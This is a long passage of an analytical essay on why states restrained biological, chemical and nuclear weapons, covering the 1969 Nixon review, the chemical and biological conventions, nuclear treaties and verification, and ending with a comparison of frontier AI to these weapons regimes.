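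According to the editors' summary of her essay, Bentley argues that policymakers have largely ignored the taboo as part of the regime against germ weapons. She wants them to "recognize, formalize, and codify" the real revulsion people feel, and suggests policies that would place it at the centre of the regime. Her proposal makes sense only if revulsion affects what governments do.

The history of the programmes is a problem for both explanations, the taboo and low usefulness. Cross and Carus put the peak at ten active programmes in the late 1970s, just after the convention entered into force. Governments had written the taboo into law in 1925 and again in 1972, but it did not prevent this peak. Low usefulness did not prevent it either, and because it was constant, it cannot by itself explain why the number rose to ten and has since fallen to a low level. Changes of government explain part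 of the fall, since the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes largely ended with the regimes that ran them.

Most biological weapons programmes after the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and concentrated on assassination, the purpose for which the CIA had stockpiled its own biological agents. Low military usefulness may explain why armies lost interest in these weapons while secret services did not, but it does not imply that the weapons have no use at all.

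The greater difficulty is that the usefulness of germ weapons depends partly on the taboo against them. Cross and Carus write that these weapons cannot serve as a strategic deterrent, because a state would have to announce that it had them, and the norm and the near-universal membership of the convention make such an announcement too damaging. If so, the norm is one reason why the weapons are of so little use. They also accept that the secrecy of the programmes suggests that norms influence how governments see these weapons. A poor state could not use a germ arsenal as an equaliser if it dared not mention it. Bentley could claim this as a success for the taboo, and Cross and Carus could count it as low usefulness, while agreeing on the facts.

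The Soviet case supports Cross and Carus in that the taboo did not stop a great power from building the weapons in quantity, but it does not settle what stopped the Soviet Union from using them. Their ranking is plausible for the nuclear powers, which would have had little need for germ weapons even without any stigma because they already had nuclear ones. It is less convincing for weaker states, which might have gained a good deal from a germ arsenal they could openly threaten to use.

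### Attempts to add verification

Parties to the convention have tried several times to make up for its lack of inspectors. In 1986 they agreed to exchange data on their permitted work, and in 1994 they set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The group worked until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. Wright found similar concerns in the files from thirty years earlier. Other governments were also partly responsible, because they had taken positions during the talks that made agreement harder. Dando and Whitby (2025), two British specialists, find it hard to avoid concluding that the convention's weakness has since "wasted" two decades.

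At the start of 2026 the convention had 189 parties. Four more states had signed without ratifying, and four had done neither. The convention has a small support unit inside the UN's disarmament office but no organisation of its own. In 2022 the parties created a working group to discuss compliance and verification, scientific advice and cooperation in peaceful biology. Barry de Vries, a legal scholar at Giessen, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) in February that the group was unlikely to produce recommendations before the review conference due in 2027, especially because of Russian obstruction. Russia had also used the complaints procedure to accuse Ukraine falsely of running germ-weapons laboratories. The accusation led to no independent investigation, so the procedure failed to settle it, as it had earlier failed to expose the Soviet programme.

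In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. De Vries replied that no such mechanism existed, that AI-assisted verification remained out of reach, and that the parties would have to negotiate any such mechanism. In *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, written at the National Defense University, Giordano (2025) called the intention promising but warned that others could adapt the same algorithms to evade the convention and mislead the monitors.

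The proposal also faces the old problem of too little information. Software might notice odd patterns in trade, publications or satellite images, but parties still do not have to declare their agents or laboratories, so the software would have much less information than an inspector. Civilian and military biology also use the same equipment and many of the same people. Cross and Carus cite the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who calls this an arms control "dead zone", in which only very intrusive checks might work, and even those may miss a violation. Giordano suggests more modest measures, namely voluntary visits by foreign experts, a standing technical body to assess disputed laboratories, and an annex to the convention that parties would update regularly as biology advances.

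### Could new biology make the weapons useful?

The convention has lasted partly because few armies want biological weapons, so it matters whether that could change. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection that advances in bioengineering could change how states weigh the benefits and drawbacks of these weapons, and that growing tension between the great powers could make them more tempting. They suggest that a state might want them for a deniable attack on a rival's economy, or as a cheaper deterrent than nuclear arms. The damage done by COVID-19 may have made such weapons more attractive.

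Cross and Carus think the uncontrollable spread of the same pandemic will have put governments off germ weapons. In October 2025 they found little reason to expect an arms race, because the number of programmes had not risen as the science advanced. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that AI may make such weapons easier to design but does not remove the difficulty of using them or the danger that they will infect the attacker. His claim that nobody has used germ weapons except in two small attacks overlooks Japan's attacks in China, but his main argument does not depend on it.

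Cross had sounded more worried four months earlier in *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?* (Mauroni and Cross, 2025), which argued that China had moved beyond twentieth-century ideas of germ warfare and that its new capabilities might be effective at every level of conflict. Mauroni and Cross could imagine China using biotechnology to gain an edge in an invasion of Taiwan. They thought the threat of retaliation would not deter China, because American leaders would hesitate to escalate against a nuclear power over an attack that caused few casualties.

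The two articles conflict less than they seem to. In both, Cross dismisses large attacks over wide areas and expects any real use to be limited, covert and secondary to other weapons. An arms race in biological weapons could be unlikely even if one country found a use for them. But the article on China rests largely on what Chinese officers and strategists have written about future war, and armies often publish speculation about weapons they never build. The American government has stopped short of saying that China has an offensive programme today.

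Some of those Chinese writings describe agents that would affect only chosen targets and cause mild or reversible injuries. The effects of such weapons, if anyone could make them, would be much easier to control than those of the weapons Nixon gave up, and lack of control was his public reason for rejecting them. Whether the new weapons would still be redundant would depend on the war. A country confident of winning with missiles and ships would gain little from them, but one unsure of its ability to land troops on a defended island might consider them worth the risk of breaking a treaty that has no inspectors.

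## Chemical weapons: kept in 1969, banned in 1993

Chemical weapons are the closest comparison to biological weapons. Nixon's officials reviewed both in 1969, judged chemical weapons useful, and kept them. Yet in 1993 governments signed a treaty that banned chemical weapons and required inspections. Either these weapons had lost their value by then, or the rule that states give up only weapons they consider useless is too simple.

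### The other half of the 1969 review

The National Security Council staff noted that lethal chemical agents take effect very quickly, whereas germ weapons had been judged too slow. The main argument for keeping chemical weapons was that a reply in kind would force the attacker's troops to wear masks and heavy suits. But the staff noted that an army that uses gas may have to wear the suits anyway. They also noted that the case for keeping the weapons assumed a war in Europe with gas but without nuclear weapons, and that nobody had estimated how likely such a war was.

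The strongest reason to keep chemical weapons was the Soviet Union. According to the interagency report of 10 November, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, Soviet plans for a general nuclear war called for about a third of the warheads on short-range missiles and rockets to be chemical. Intelligence officials also believed that Moscow would not use gas first in a conventional war against an opponent that could retaliate with it.

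The American chemical arsenal was in poor shape for retaliation. It held about 30,000 tons of agent, but 13,000 tons of this was mustard gas, which officials called obsolete. The stocks in Germany would have lasted six to ten days in combat. According to the Nixon Library minutes, Kissinger's group had told the drafters to define an adequate capacity to retaliate, but in the finished report, officials admitted that they could not agree on one.

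The minutes of the National Security Council meeting on 18 November, reprinted in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014), show that the military valued chemical weapons more than biological ones. General Wheeler, who had defended both programmes, told Nixon that chemical weapons served mainly as a deterrent, and that no one had ever started using gas against a nation that had it. He later conceded, "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]". Laird said that germ weapons had no deterrent value. DuBridge, the science adviser, thought gas would be a better response to an attack than nuclear weapons.

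This is good evidence that the officials did value the two weapons differently, since they were speaking in private and Wheeler had no reason to play down a programme he wanted to keep. But the political consequences of keeping them differed too. Elliot Richardson, the Under Secretary of State, told the meeting that there was no significant international pressure to give up chemical stockpiles, whereas the staff had called the consequences of keeping a full germ arsenal unacceptable. Nixon therefore had a military reason to keep chemical weapons and was under little diplomatic pressure to give them up.

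### From new shells to a treaty

The Pentagon wanted to wait for binary shells before making more chemical weapons. These shells hold two relatively harmless components that combine only after firing, so they would be safer to store and move, which was attractive after the accidents of the late 1960s. According to the 1969 report, they would be available in 1974 at the earliest, but the army did not start making them until 1987.

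Congress was one reason for the delay. Laws of 1969 and 1970 restricted the transport, open-air testing and procurement of lethal chemical weapons, according to the government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). Mauroni, an Air Force specialist who regrets the outcome, complains that Congress kept treating chemical and germ weapons as one subject, which Laird had tried to prevent. President Reagan eventually persuaded Congress to pay for new production. His successor, George H. W. Bush, cancelled the programme because he expected a global treaty, and production ended in 1990. That June, Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their countries' stocks.

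The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Its members may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), enforces these rules. The OPCW inspects members routinely, can carry out "challenge inspections" when a member is accused of cheating, sends missions to investigate reports of use, and oversees the destruction of stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned weapons that governments valued less, provides for none of this.

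The 1993 treaty also bans armies from using tear gas as a method of warfare, though police may still use it. Nixon had insisted on keeping the right to use it. The 1969 report explained that American commanders in Vietnam used it to drive enemy soldiers out of bunkers, with fewer American deaths than attacking with guns and bayonets. The Pentagon bought 4 million pounds of it in the 1969 budget year, mostly for Vietnam. Scharre and Lamberth call it perverse that a government may use a gas on rioters but not on enemy soldiers. The rule makes more sense as a way of keeping the ban clear, because soldiers under attack cannot easily tell one gas from another.

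### What had changed by 1993

The end of the Cold War best explains the timing. In 1969 the staff had named the Soviet Union as the only current chemical threat to the United States, and Wheeler had argued for an arsenal because the other side had one. A weapon kept mainly to answer the same weapon loses most of its purpose if the rival gives it up too. So the United States could give up its chemical weapons without deciding that its generals had been wrong about them, provided it could verify that the Soviet Union was doing the same.

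This explanation fits the Soviet Union less well. American intelligence thought the Soviet army valued gas for attack as well as deterrence, for instance in mountains, where artillery and aircraft struggled to hit their targets.

It is harder to show that chemical weapons lost military value. The United States was still making new shells in 1990, so its government still saw some use for them. But it had made none between 1969 and 1987, and a superpower that expected to depend on gas would be unlikely to wait that long. The pause suggests that chemical weapons were useful but that the armed forces could manage without them.

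Fear that chemical weapons would spread was a motive in 1969 as well. The interagency report warned that a state with even a limited industrial base could acquire crude chemical or germ weapons at modest cost, and noted that Egypt had recently used gas in Yemen, but officials kept the American stock. Iraq then used gas on a large scale in its 1980–1988 war with Iran and against resistance at home. This gave the great powers a stronger reason to want a ban that covered every country, since they had other ways to win wars and weaker states might not.

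The stigma against chemical weapons was even older, and it had not stopped the United States from keeping them in 1969. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that stigma can grow over time if a weapon seems to cause needless suffering or gives no decisive advantage. Iraq's attacks may have strengthened the stigma, but they also increased the fear that chemical weapons would spread, so it is hard to tell which moved governments. Stigma and this fear together probably explain why governments chose to abolish chemical weapons, since the end of the Cold War alone might have led only to lower limits, as it did for nuclear arms.

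### Does gas still have military value?

Scharre and Lamberth think armies have given up a military advantage by not using gas. Gas masks narrow soldiers' vision, make breathing difficult and spoil their aim, so the mere threat of gas can slow an enemy down. They argue that far more states would use gas if military value were all that mattered, and that most hold back because the extra suffering and the fear of retaliation in kind outweigh the advantage.

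The historian Bret Devereaux argues the opposite on his blog, in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020). At school he learned that the world had become too moral for gas. He now thinks that the strongest armies gave it up because it does not work for them, and he offers three reasons:

- Protection is cheap. A modern mask and suit together cost around $500, less than a soldier's rifle, while no equipment that a soldier can carry will stop a large bomb.
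- Gas gets in the attacker's way. Modern armies win by moving faster than the defender can react, and ground that their own weapons have contaminated slows them down.
- Gas has a poor record. It failed to break the stalemate of the First World War, in which high explosive caused far more casualties for the same weight. In the Second, he doubts that Stalin would have held back a war-winning weapon with the German army outside Moscow.

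He concludes that gas is useful mainly for fighting between armies in fixed positions or for terrorising civilians.

Devereaux, Scharre and Lamberth all accept that soldiers can protect themselves against gas, but Devereaux emphasizes the lives that masks save, while Scharre and Lamberth focus on how much wearing them reduces fighting power. Devereaux's second reason answers part of their case, since an attacker whose own troops must also wear suits gains less from burdening the enemy, as the staff of 1969 had noticed. The answer is only partial because the threat of gas burdens the enemy without contaminating anything. The Soviet plans are also a problem for Devereaux's argument, since a first-rate army that meant to win by moving fast apparently gave gas a large role.

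Gas seems to have some value to a strong army, but seldom enough to justify the trouble it brings. If so, the 1993 treaty shows that states can give up a weapon of moderate value when their rivals do the same and inspectors can check, but not that they would give up one that decides wars.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. International teams removed and destroyed the stocks it declared, but chemical attacks continued. In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In January 2023 they reached the same conclusion about a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, which killed 43 people.

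In April 2021, members of the convention suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges, including its vote. Wasil and colleagues attribute the suspension to Syria's use of chemical weapons and its failure to comply with inspections. The penalty was mild for a government fighting for its survival. Inspectors could establish what had happened, but they could not stop Syria from using the weapons. Nobody managed to establish as much about the Soviet germ programme while it was running.

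Scharre and Lamberth observe that President Bashar al-Assad did not have to fear retribution when he gassed his own people. The journalist Zach Dorfman, interviewed in Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018), says that great powers stopped using gas on each other after the First World War, and that the weaker a people was, the more likely a state was to use gas against them.

### Ukraine

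Ukraine and Russia have accused each other of using chemical weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In May 2024 the OPCW found both sides' claims "insufficiently substantiated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. The OPCW confirmed a use for the first time on 18 November 2024, after two laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from a Ukrainian trench near the village of Illinka, where an attack took place on 20 September. It did not say who was responsible. Defence Blog's *OPCW confirms use of banned gas in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian officials supplied the samples, which were a grenade shell and two lots of soil.

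By June 2025 the OPCW had issued three such reports. According to *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, Russia's mission in The Hague objected that the OPCW had no mandate to investigate during a technical assistance visit and had ignored Russian evidence. TASS added that only Ukrainians had collected the samples. This does limit the findings, which prove that the samples contained tear gas but not who had used it.

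Ukraine tried to fill the gap by investigating the Illinka attack itself, and sent the results to the convention's members in 2026. It found that a Russian state enterprise mass-produces grenades of the type used and that a military arsenal supplies them to front-line units, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. Because Ukraine is a party to the war, its conclusions need independent checking, although OPCW staff confirmed that its procedures met the agency's standards. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*. Russia denies using illegal munitions, and in March its envoy accused Ukraine of developing chemical weapons with foreign help, according to TASS's *Ukraine’s chemical weapon provocations, terrorism*.

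The scale of Russia's chemical attacks in Ukraine is uncertain. Ukraine counted more than 12,500 cases by March 2026, according to LB.ua's *Росія понад 125 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026), and more than 14,000 by November. Stol.it's *Russland setzte Tränengas gegen ukrainische Truppen ein* reports that about 3,000 of these cases required medical treatment. The OPCW has confirmed tear gas in only a handful, and Ukraine's own specialists often cannot identify the substance used. In one month of autumn 2024, they identified it in only 15 of 323 recorded attacks.

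Russian forces use the tactic that American commanders praised in Vietnam. Their drones drop gas grenades into trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where other drones or artillery can kill them. Devereaux left tear gas out of his argument, but the war fits his theory, since gas should be most useful where armies fight from fixed positions. The war also shows that the treaty forbids something of practical value, and that a government under enough pressure may start using it again.

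### Opponents who cannot reply in kind

Syria and Ukraine both fit Wheeler's 1969 claim that nobody starts using gas against an enemy who has it. But the claim is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks. Few countries have had gas since the First World War, and almost none admit to having it now, so nearly any victim would be unable to retaliate with gas. In the First World War, both sides had gas for most of the fighting and kept using it.

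A successful ban also removes the threat of retaliation in kind that Wheeler relied on. Countries that have destroyed their stocks must rely instead on sanctions, conventional weapons or the attacker's own scruples. Ukraine could probably obtain tear gas easily, since police forces hold it. If it has not used it in combat, as it says, the most likely reasons are the law and its dependence on Western governments that take the ban seriously.

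Russia's conduct is harder to explain. The OPCW has not confirmed any use of nerve agents at the front. Ukraine has none, so fear of retaliation in kind cannot explain this apparent restraint. Russia may expect a strong Western reaction, or it may think that nerve agents would gain it little against troops with masks, which is close to Devereaux's view. The Carnegie Council essay *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* predicted that chemical attacks would continue and that the system for preventing them would weaken. The attacks have continued, but the OPCW still had 193 members in November 2026, as many as in 2024.

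## Nuclear weapons: limits without abolition

Governments gave up gas, a weapon of moderate value, once their rivals did the same and inspectors could verify it. Nuclear weapons are a harder case because the states that have them consider them indispensable. American nuclear arms were one reason why germ weapons seemed redundant in 1969. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons, but no state that has them has joined it. Governments have instead capped the size of arsenals, banned particular types of nuclear weapon, persuaded most states never to acquire any, and sometimes restrained themselves without signing an agreement.

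### Caps on numbers

Once a state can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, another thousand warheads add little to its power. The United States and the Soviet Union both had this ability by the early 1970s, so each could accept a cap without losing the ability it valued most. Some planners still wanted more warheads, chiefly to destroy the other side's missiles before launch, which helps explain why the first limits were loose.

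The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in 1972, together called SALT I. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding them by fitting several to each missile. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the US Senate never approved a second agreement, SALT II, although both governments broadly observed it until 1986. Deep cuts in long-range weapons came only with START I, signed in 1991, which allowed each side 6,000 warheads.

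New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia to each deploy 1,550 long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. That was 74% fewer warheads than START I had permitted, but the comparison makes the treaty look slightly stricter than it was. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, and it did not limit stored warheads or short-range weapons. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* cites estimates that each country has about 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 of them deployed. The bomber rule probably explains how both could deploy more than 1,550 and still comply.

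The treaty weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the caps. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were seeking its defeat in Ukraine. His objection illustrates the danger that Coe and Vaynman see in inspections. Even without inspectors, the American government concluded "with high confidence" that Russia had made no large-scale breach of the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. President Trump nevertheless called the treaty a "bad deal" and complained of gross violations.

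New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year, but Washington never formally replied. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that American officials wanted a new agreement covering Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join talks, arguing that the two larger powers should cut first. It has more than 600 warheads, far fewer than Russia or the United States, so it has less reason to consider another hundred superfluous.

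Both former parties to New START can now add stored warheads to existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of the treaty, warned the Senate that Russia could do this quickly. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds yet for early three-way disarmament negotiations, the state outlet RT reported in *Рябков* (2026).

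### Bans on a destabilising type

The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited missile defences. Such defences can be dangerous because a state that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one. Neither side gave up much, because the interceptors of the time could not have stopped a large attack. The United States shut down its only site in 1976.

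Interest in missile defences revived under President Reagan, who proposed a shield called the Strategic Defense Initiative. At Reykjavik in 1986 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over the shield, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports. By 2001 the technology had improved, and President George W. Bush wanted protection against smaller states such as North Korea. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002.

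Moscow had said that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for leaving START I. It stayed in START I, and in 2002 the two countries signed another treaty, SORT, which capped deployed warheads at 2,200. SORT had no verification of its own, and its limits applied for only one day. The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis called it "domestic political theater". Still, the end of the ABM Treaty did not cause the immediate collapse of arms control that the Soviet warning implied.

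The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further than any cap by banning all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. These were modern, recently deployed weapons, but they were partly redundant because aircraft, submarines and longer-range missiles could hit many of the same targets. They were also dangerous to keep because some could reach their targets within minutes, leaving leaders little time to recognise a false alarm.

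In 2014, 26 years after the treaty entered into force, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many missiles of the kind it banned. This suggests that such missiles had become more useful to the United States as its attention moved to Asia, where it had fewer bases for matching China's force. It is hard to say whether a Russian breach alone would have ended the treaty.

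### Pledges not to acquire the weapon

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built their own weapons. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal several years before acquiring nuclear weapons.

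*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As far as anyone knows, none obtained them while still a member. This is a remarkable record, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that states will give up a useful weapon. Many members could not easily have built a bomb. Of those that could, several, including West Germany and Japan, were under American protection. A bomb of their own would have been partly redundant and might have ended the alliance. The states that stayed out of the treaty had dangerous neighbours and less reliable protectors.

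The treaty also provides for inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members must declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks these declarations through visits, cameras, seals and samples. It aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared site. The original inspection system had a large gap because it was not equipped to find secret sites.

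Iraq exploited the gap by working on a bomb in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. The outside world learned how close it had come only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places and take samples almost anywhere to test for traces of nuclear material. More than half of the non-nuclear members have accepted it, but it remains voluntary. Even where it applies, doubts take years to settle. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared nuclear activity.

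### Restraint without a treaty

Scharre and Lamberth consider tacit restraint rare, since states usually need a formal text to make clear what each expects of the other. The neutron bomb is the closest nuclear example. It is a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast, so it could kill tank crews while doing less damage to nearby towns. The United States planned to put neutron bombs in Western Europe to stop a Soviet invasion. President Carter postponed production in 1978 after a public outcry and with allied governments reluctant to take them. Reagan ordered production in 1981 but kept the weapons on American soil. France and China tested neutron bombs, but neither is known to have deployed any.

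Governments signed no agreement on the weapon, and it never became a normal part of any arsenal. But rivals may not have reached any understanding, because each government had its own reasons to stop. Critics feared that a less destructive bomb would make leaders readier to start a nuclear war. Armies also had other ways to destroy tanks, including the nuclear weapons already in Europe. The case therefore fits the redundancy explanation at least as well as it fits tacit agreement.

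A clearer case of matching restraint came in the autumn of 1991. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and overseas bases and destroy those fired from land, and Gorbachev responded within days with similar steps. This was faster than a treaty, which would have taken years while the Soviet Union was falling apart, but neither side could check the other's compliance. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in short-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and a reason not to prolong New START.

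Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, also made restraint conditional after that treaty expired, telling parliament in February 2026 that Russia would keep to the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Without inspections or exchanges of data, each side must rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other is staying within the limits.

### What made the limits work

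In 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention and, within weeks, the SALT I agreements. Neither the convention nor the agreements provided for inspectors, which Moscow had rejected in both negotiations. Each government could check the missile limits by counting the other's silos from satellites, but it had to trust the other to keep the convention, because satellites could not show what was growing inside a laboratory.

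The nuclear limits were also reciprocal, whereas Nixon had given up biological weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union did. No president would have done the same with long-range missiles. Each side accepted a cap because the other did, and each could start building again if the other cheated.

Verification took a long time to develop. Fifteen years passed between SALT I and the first on-site inspections of missiles, under the INF Treaty, and START I then extended inspections to long-range weapons. Inspectors often did simple work, such as counting missiles, measuring them and reading serial numbers. Each side also promised not to hide its weapons from the other's satellites. At a few missile factories, teams of 30 lived nearby and watched the exits day and night. Baker points out that the strongest system of each kind grew out of a weaker one, because governments accepted intrusion more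 easily after trying it where less was at stake. He hopes verification of AI agreements could develop in the same way.

Negotiators also had to make inspection safe for the country being inspected. Under New START, Russia and the United States could put soft covers over the warheads on a missile, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. START I let a country suspend most of the checks in a crisis while it dispersed its forces for protection.

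Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems. He considers American monitoring of the INF Treaty probably adequate because it caught Russia's alleged breach, though it could not make Russia comply. This record is limited evidence, since few states have tried to cheat under these systems and the public would not know of an undiscovered violation. Moscow and Washington apparently never tried the most serious kind of cheating, which is to keep far more long-range weapons than a treaty allows. Good monitoring may explain that, but so may the small value of extra warheads.

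| Agreement | What it restrained | Main checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | IAEA inspections | In force; North Korea withdrew |
| SALT I launcher limits, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Lapsed in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | American withdrawal, 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | Inspections and satellites | American withdrawal, 2019 |
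| START I, 1991 | Warheads, missiles and bombers | Inspections and satellites | Expired in 2009 |
| SORT, 2002 | Deployed warheads | None of its own | Replaced in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | Warheads, missiles and bombers | Inspections and satellites | Expired in 2026 |

The agreements between the two superpowers were all partial, and none is still in force. Later agreements replaced some of them. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, and ended when a banned weapon looked more useful or one side stopped trusting the other. Scharre and Lamberth think agreements that hold only until technology or politics changes can still be worth having. Three decades without a race in missile defences probably made both countries safer, but such a ban is not a permanent renunciation.

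### South Africa gives up a finished arsenal

In *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Kang quotes Trump as saying in Shenzhen, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them". South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs and had begun a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered them dismantled, and in July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. He first told parliament about the bombs in March 1993. IAEA inspectors then examined the programme and found no sign that any bomb remained.

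South African planners had not expected to win a war with these weapons. They planned to say nothing about them unless Soviet-backed forces threatened the country. They would then tell Western governments privately and, if that brought no help, test a bomb openly, hoping that the West would step in to prevent a nuclear war. The bombs were therefore useful only while the government feared an invasion and believed it could frighten the West into helping.

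That danger had largely passed before de Klerk took office. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed that some 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola and that neighbouring Namibia would become independent. De Klerk cited these changes and the end of the Cold War when he explained his decision, and he said the deterrent had become superfluous. He had an interest in making the decision look sensible, but the troop agreement came before it and had nothing to do with it. The agreement is therefore evidence, independent of both his account and the disarmament itself, that the arsenal had lost much of its military value.

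Reduced danger does not fully explain why South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, because Britain and France also faced less danger after the Cold War and kept theirs. Unlike them, South Africa was isolated and under sanctions because of apartheid, its system of white rule, and keeping the bomb would have been an obstacle to normal relations with other countries. The arsenal was also secret, so it brought the country no prestige, and no party or public campaign could defend it. Secrecy shielded the Soviet biological weapons programme from questions about its purpose, but South Africa's president questioned what the arsenal was for.

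Many people suspect that white leaders also did not want a government led by Nelson Mandela's African National Congress to inherit the bombs. The timing fits, since de Klerk released Mandela and ordered the dismantling in the same month, February 1990, but no published document proves it. If the suspicion is right, de Klerk's government still thought the weapons would be valuable, at least to another government, much as American officials in 1969 feared what weaker states might do with germ weapons.

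South Africa's disarmament shows that a state can give up a working nuclear arsenal, but not that it will do so while it still faces the enemy it built the weapons to counter. Ukraine's case is closer to that situation. Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia by 1996, in exchange for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. It had never been able to launch the weapons independently, so it gave up less than a usable arsenal. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, which makes it harder to persuade other threatened states to accept such assurances.

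## What frontier AI offers armed forces, and how reliably

Frontier AI has no single military purpose. The same model can summarise reports, help choose targets and look for weaknesses in computer networks, whereas governments that limited nuclear weapons knew roughly what those weapons were for. Dasdan argues that frontier AI is harder to restrain than any weapon states have brought under control. He compares AI on eight dimensions with nuclear weapons, and with chemical and biological weapons as a single group, and finds AI the hardest case on all eight.

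### The eight dimensions

| Dimension | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military work | Partly possible | Possible, by monitoring enrichment | Impossible |
| Verification | Visible facilities | Detectable materials | Invisible software |
| Cost to reputation | High (taboo) | High (stigma) | Low (prestige) |
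| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Warning time | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Motives | Military only | Military only | Military and economic together |

Three of the eight rows (AI's strategic value, the difficulty of separating civilian from military work, and the mixture of motives) largely reflect the same fact, that AI is useful to companies and armies alike. Dasdan calls the second of these decisive, because a country could stop military AI only by stopping civilian AI, at ruinous cost to its economy. That is a good reason to doubt that governments will ban AI development, but a weaker objection to rules on military use, which leave civilian work alone. The 1993 ban on chemical weapons, for example, left a large civilian chemical industry in business.

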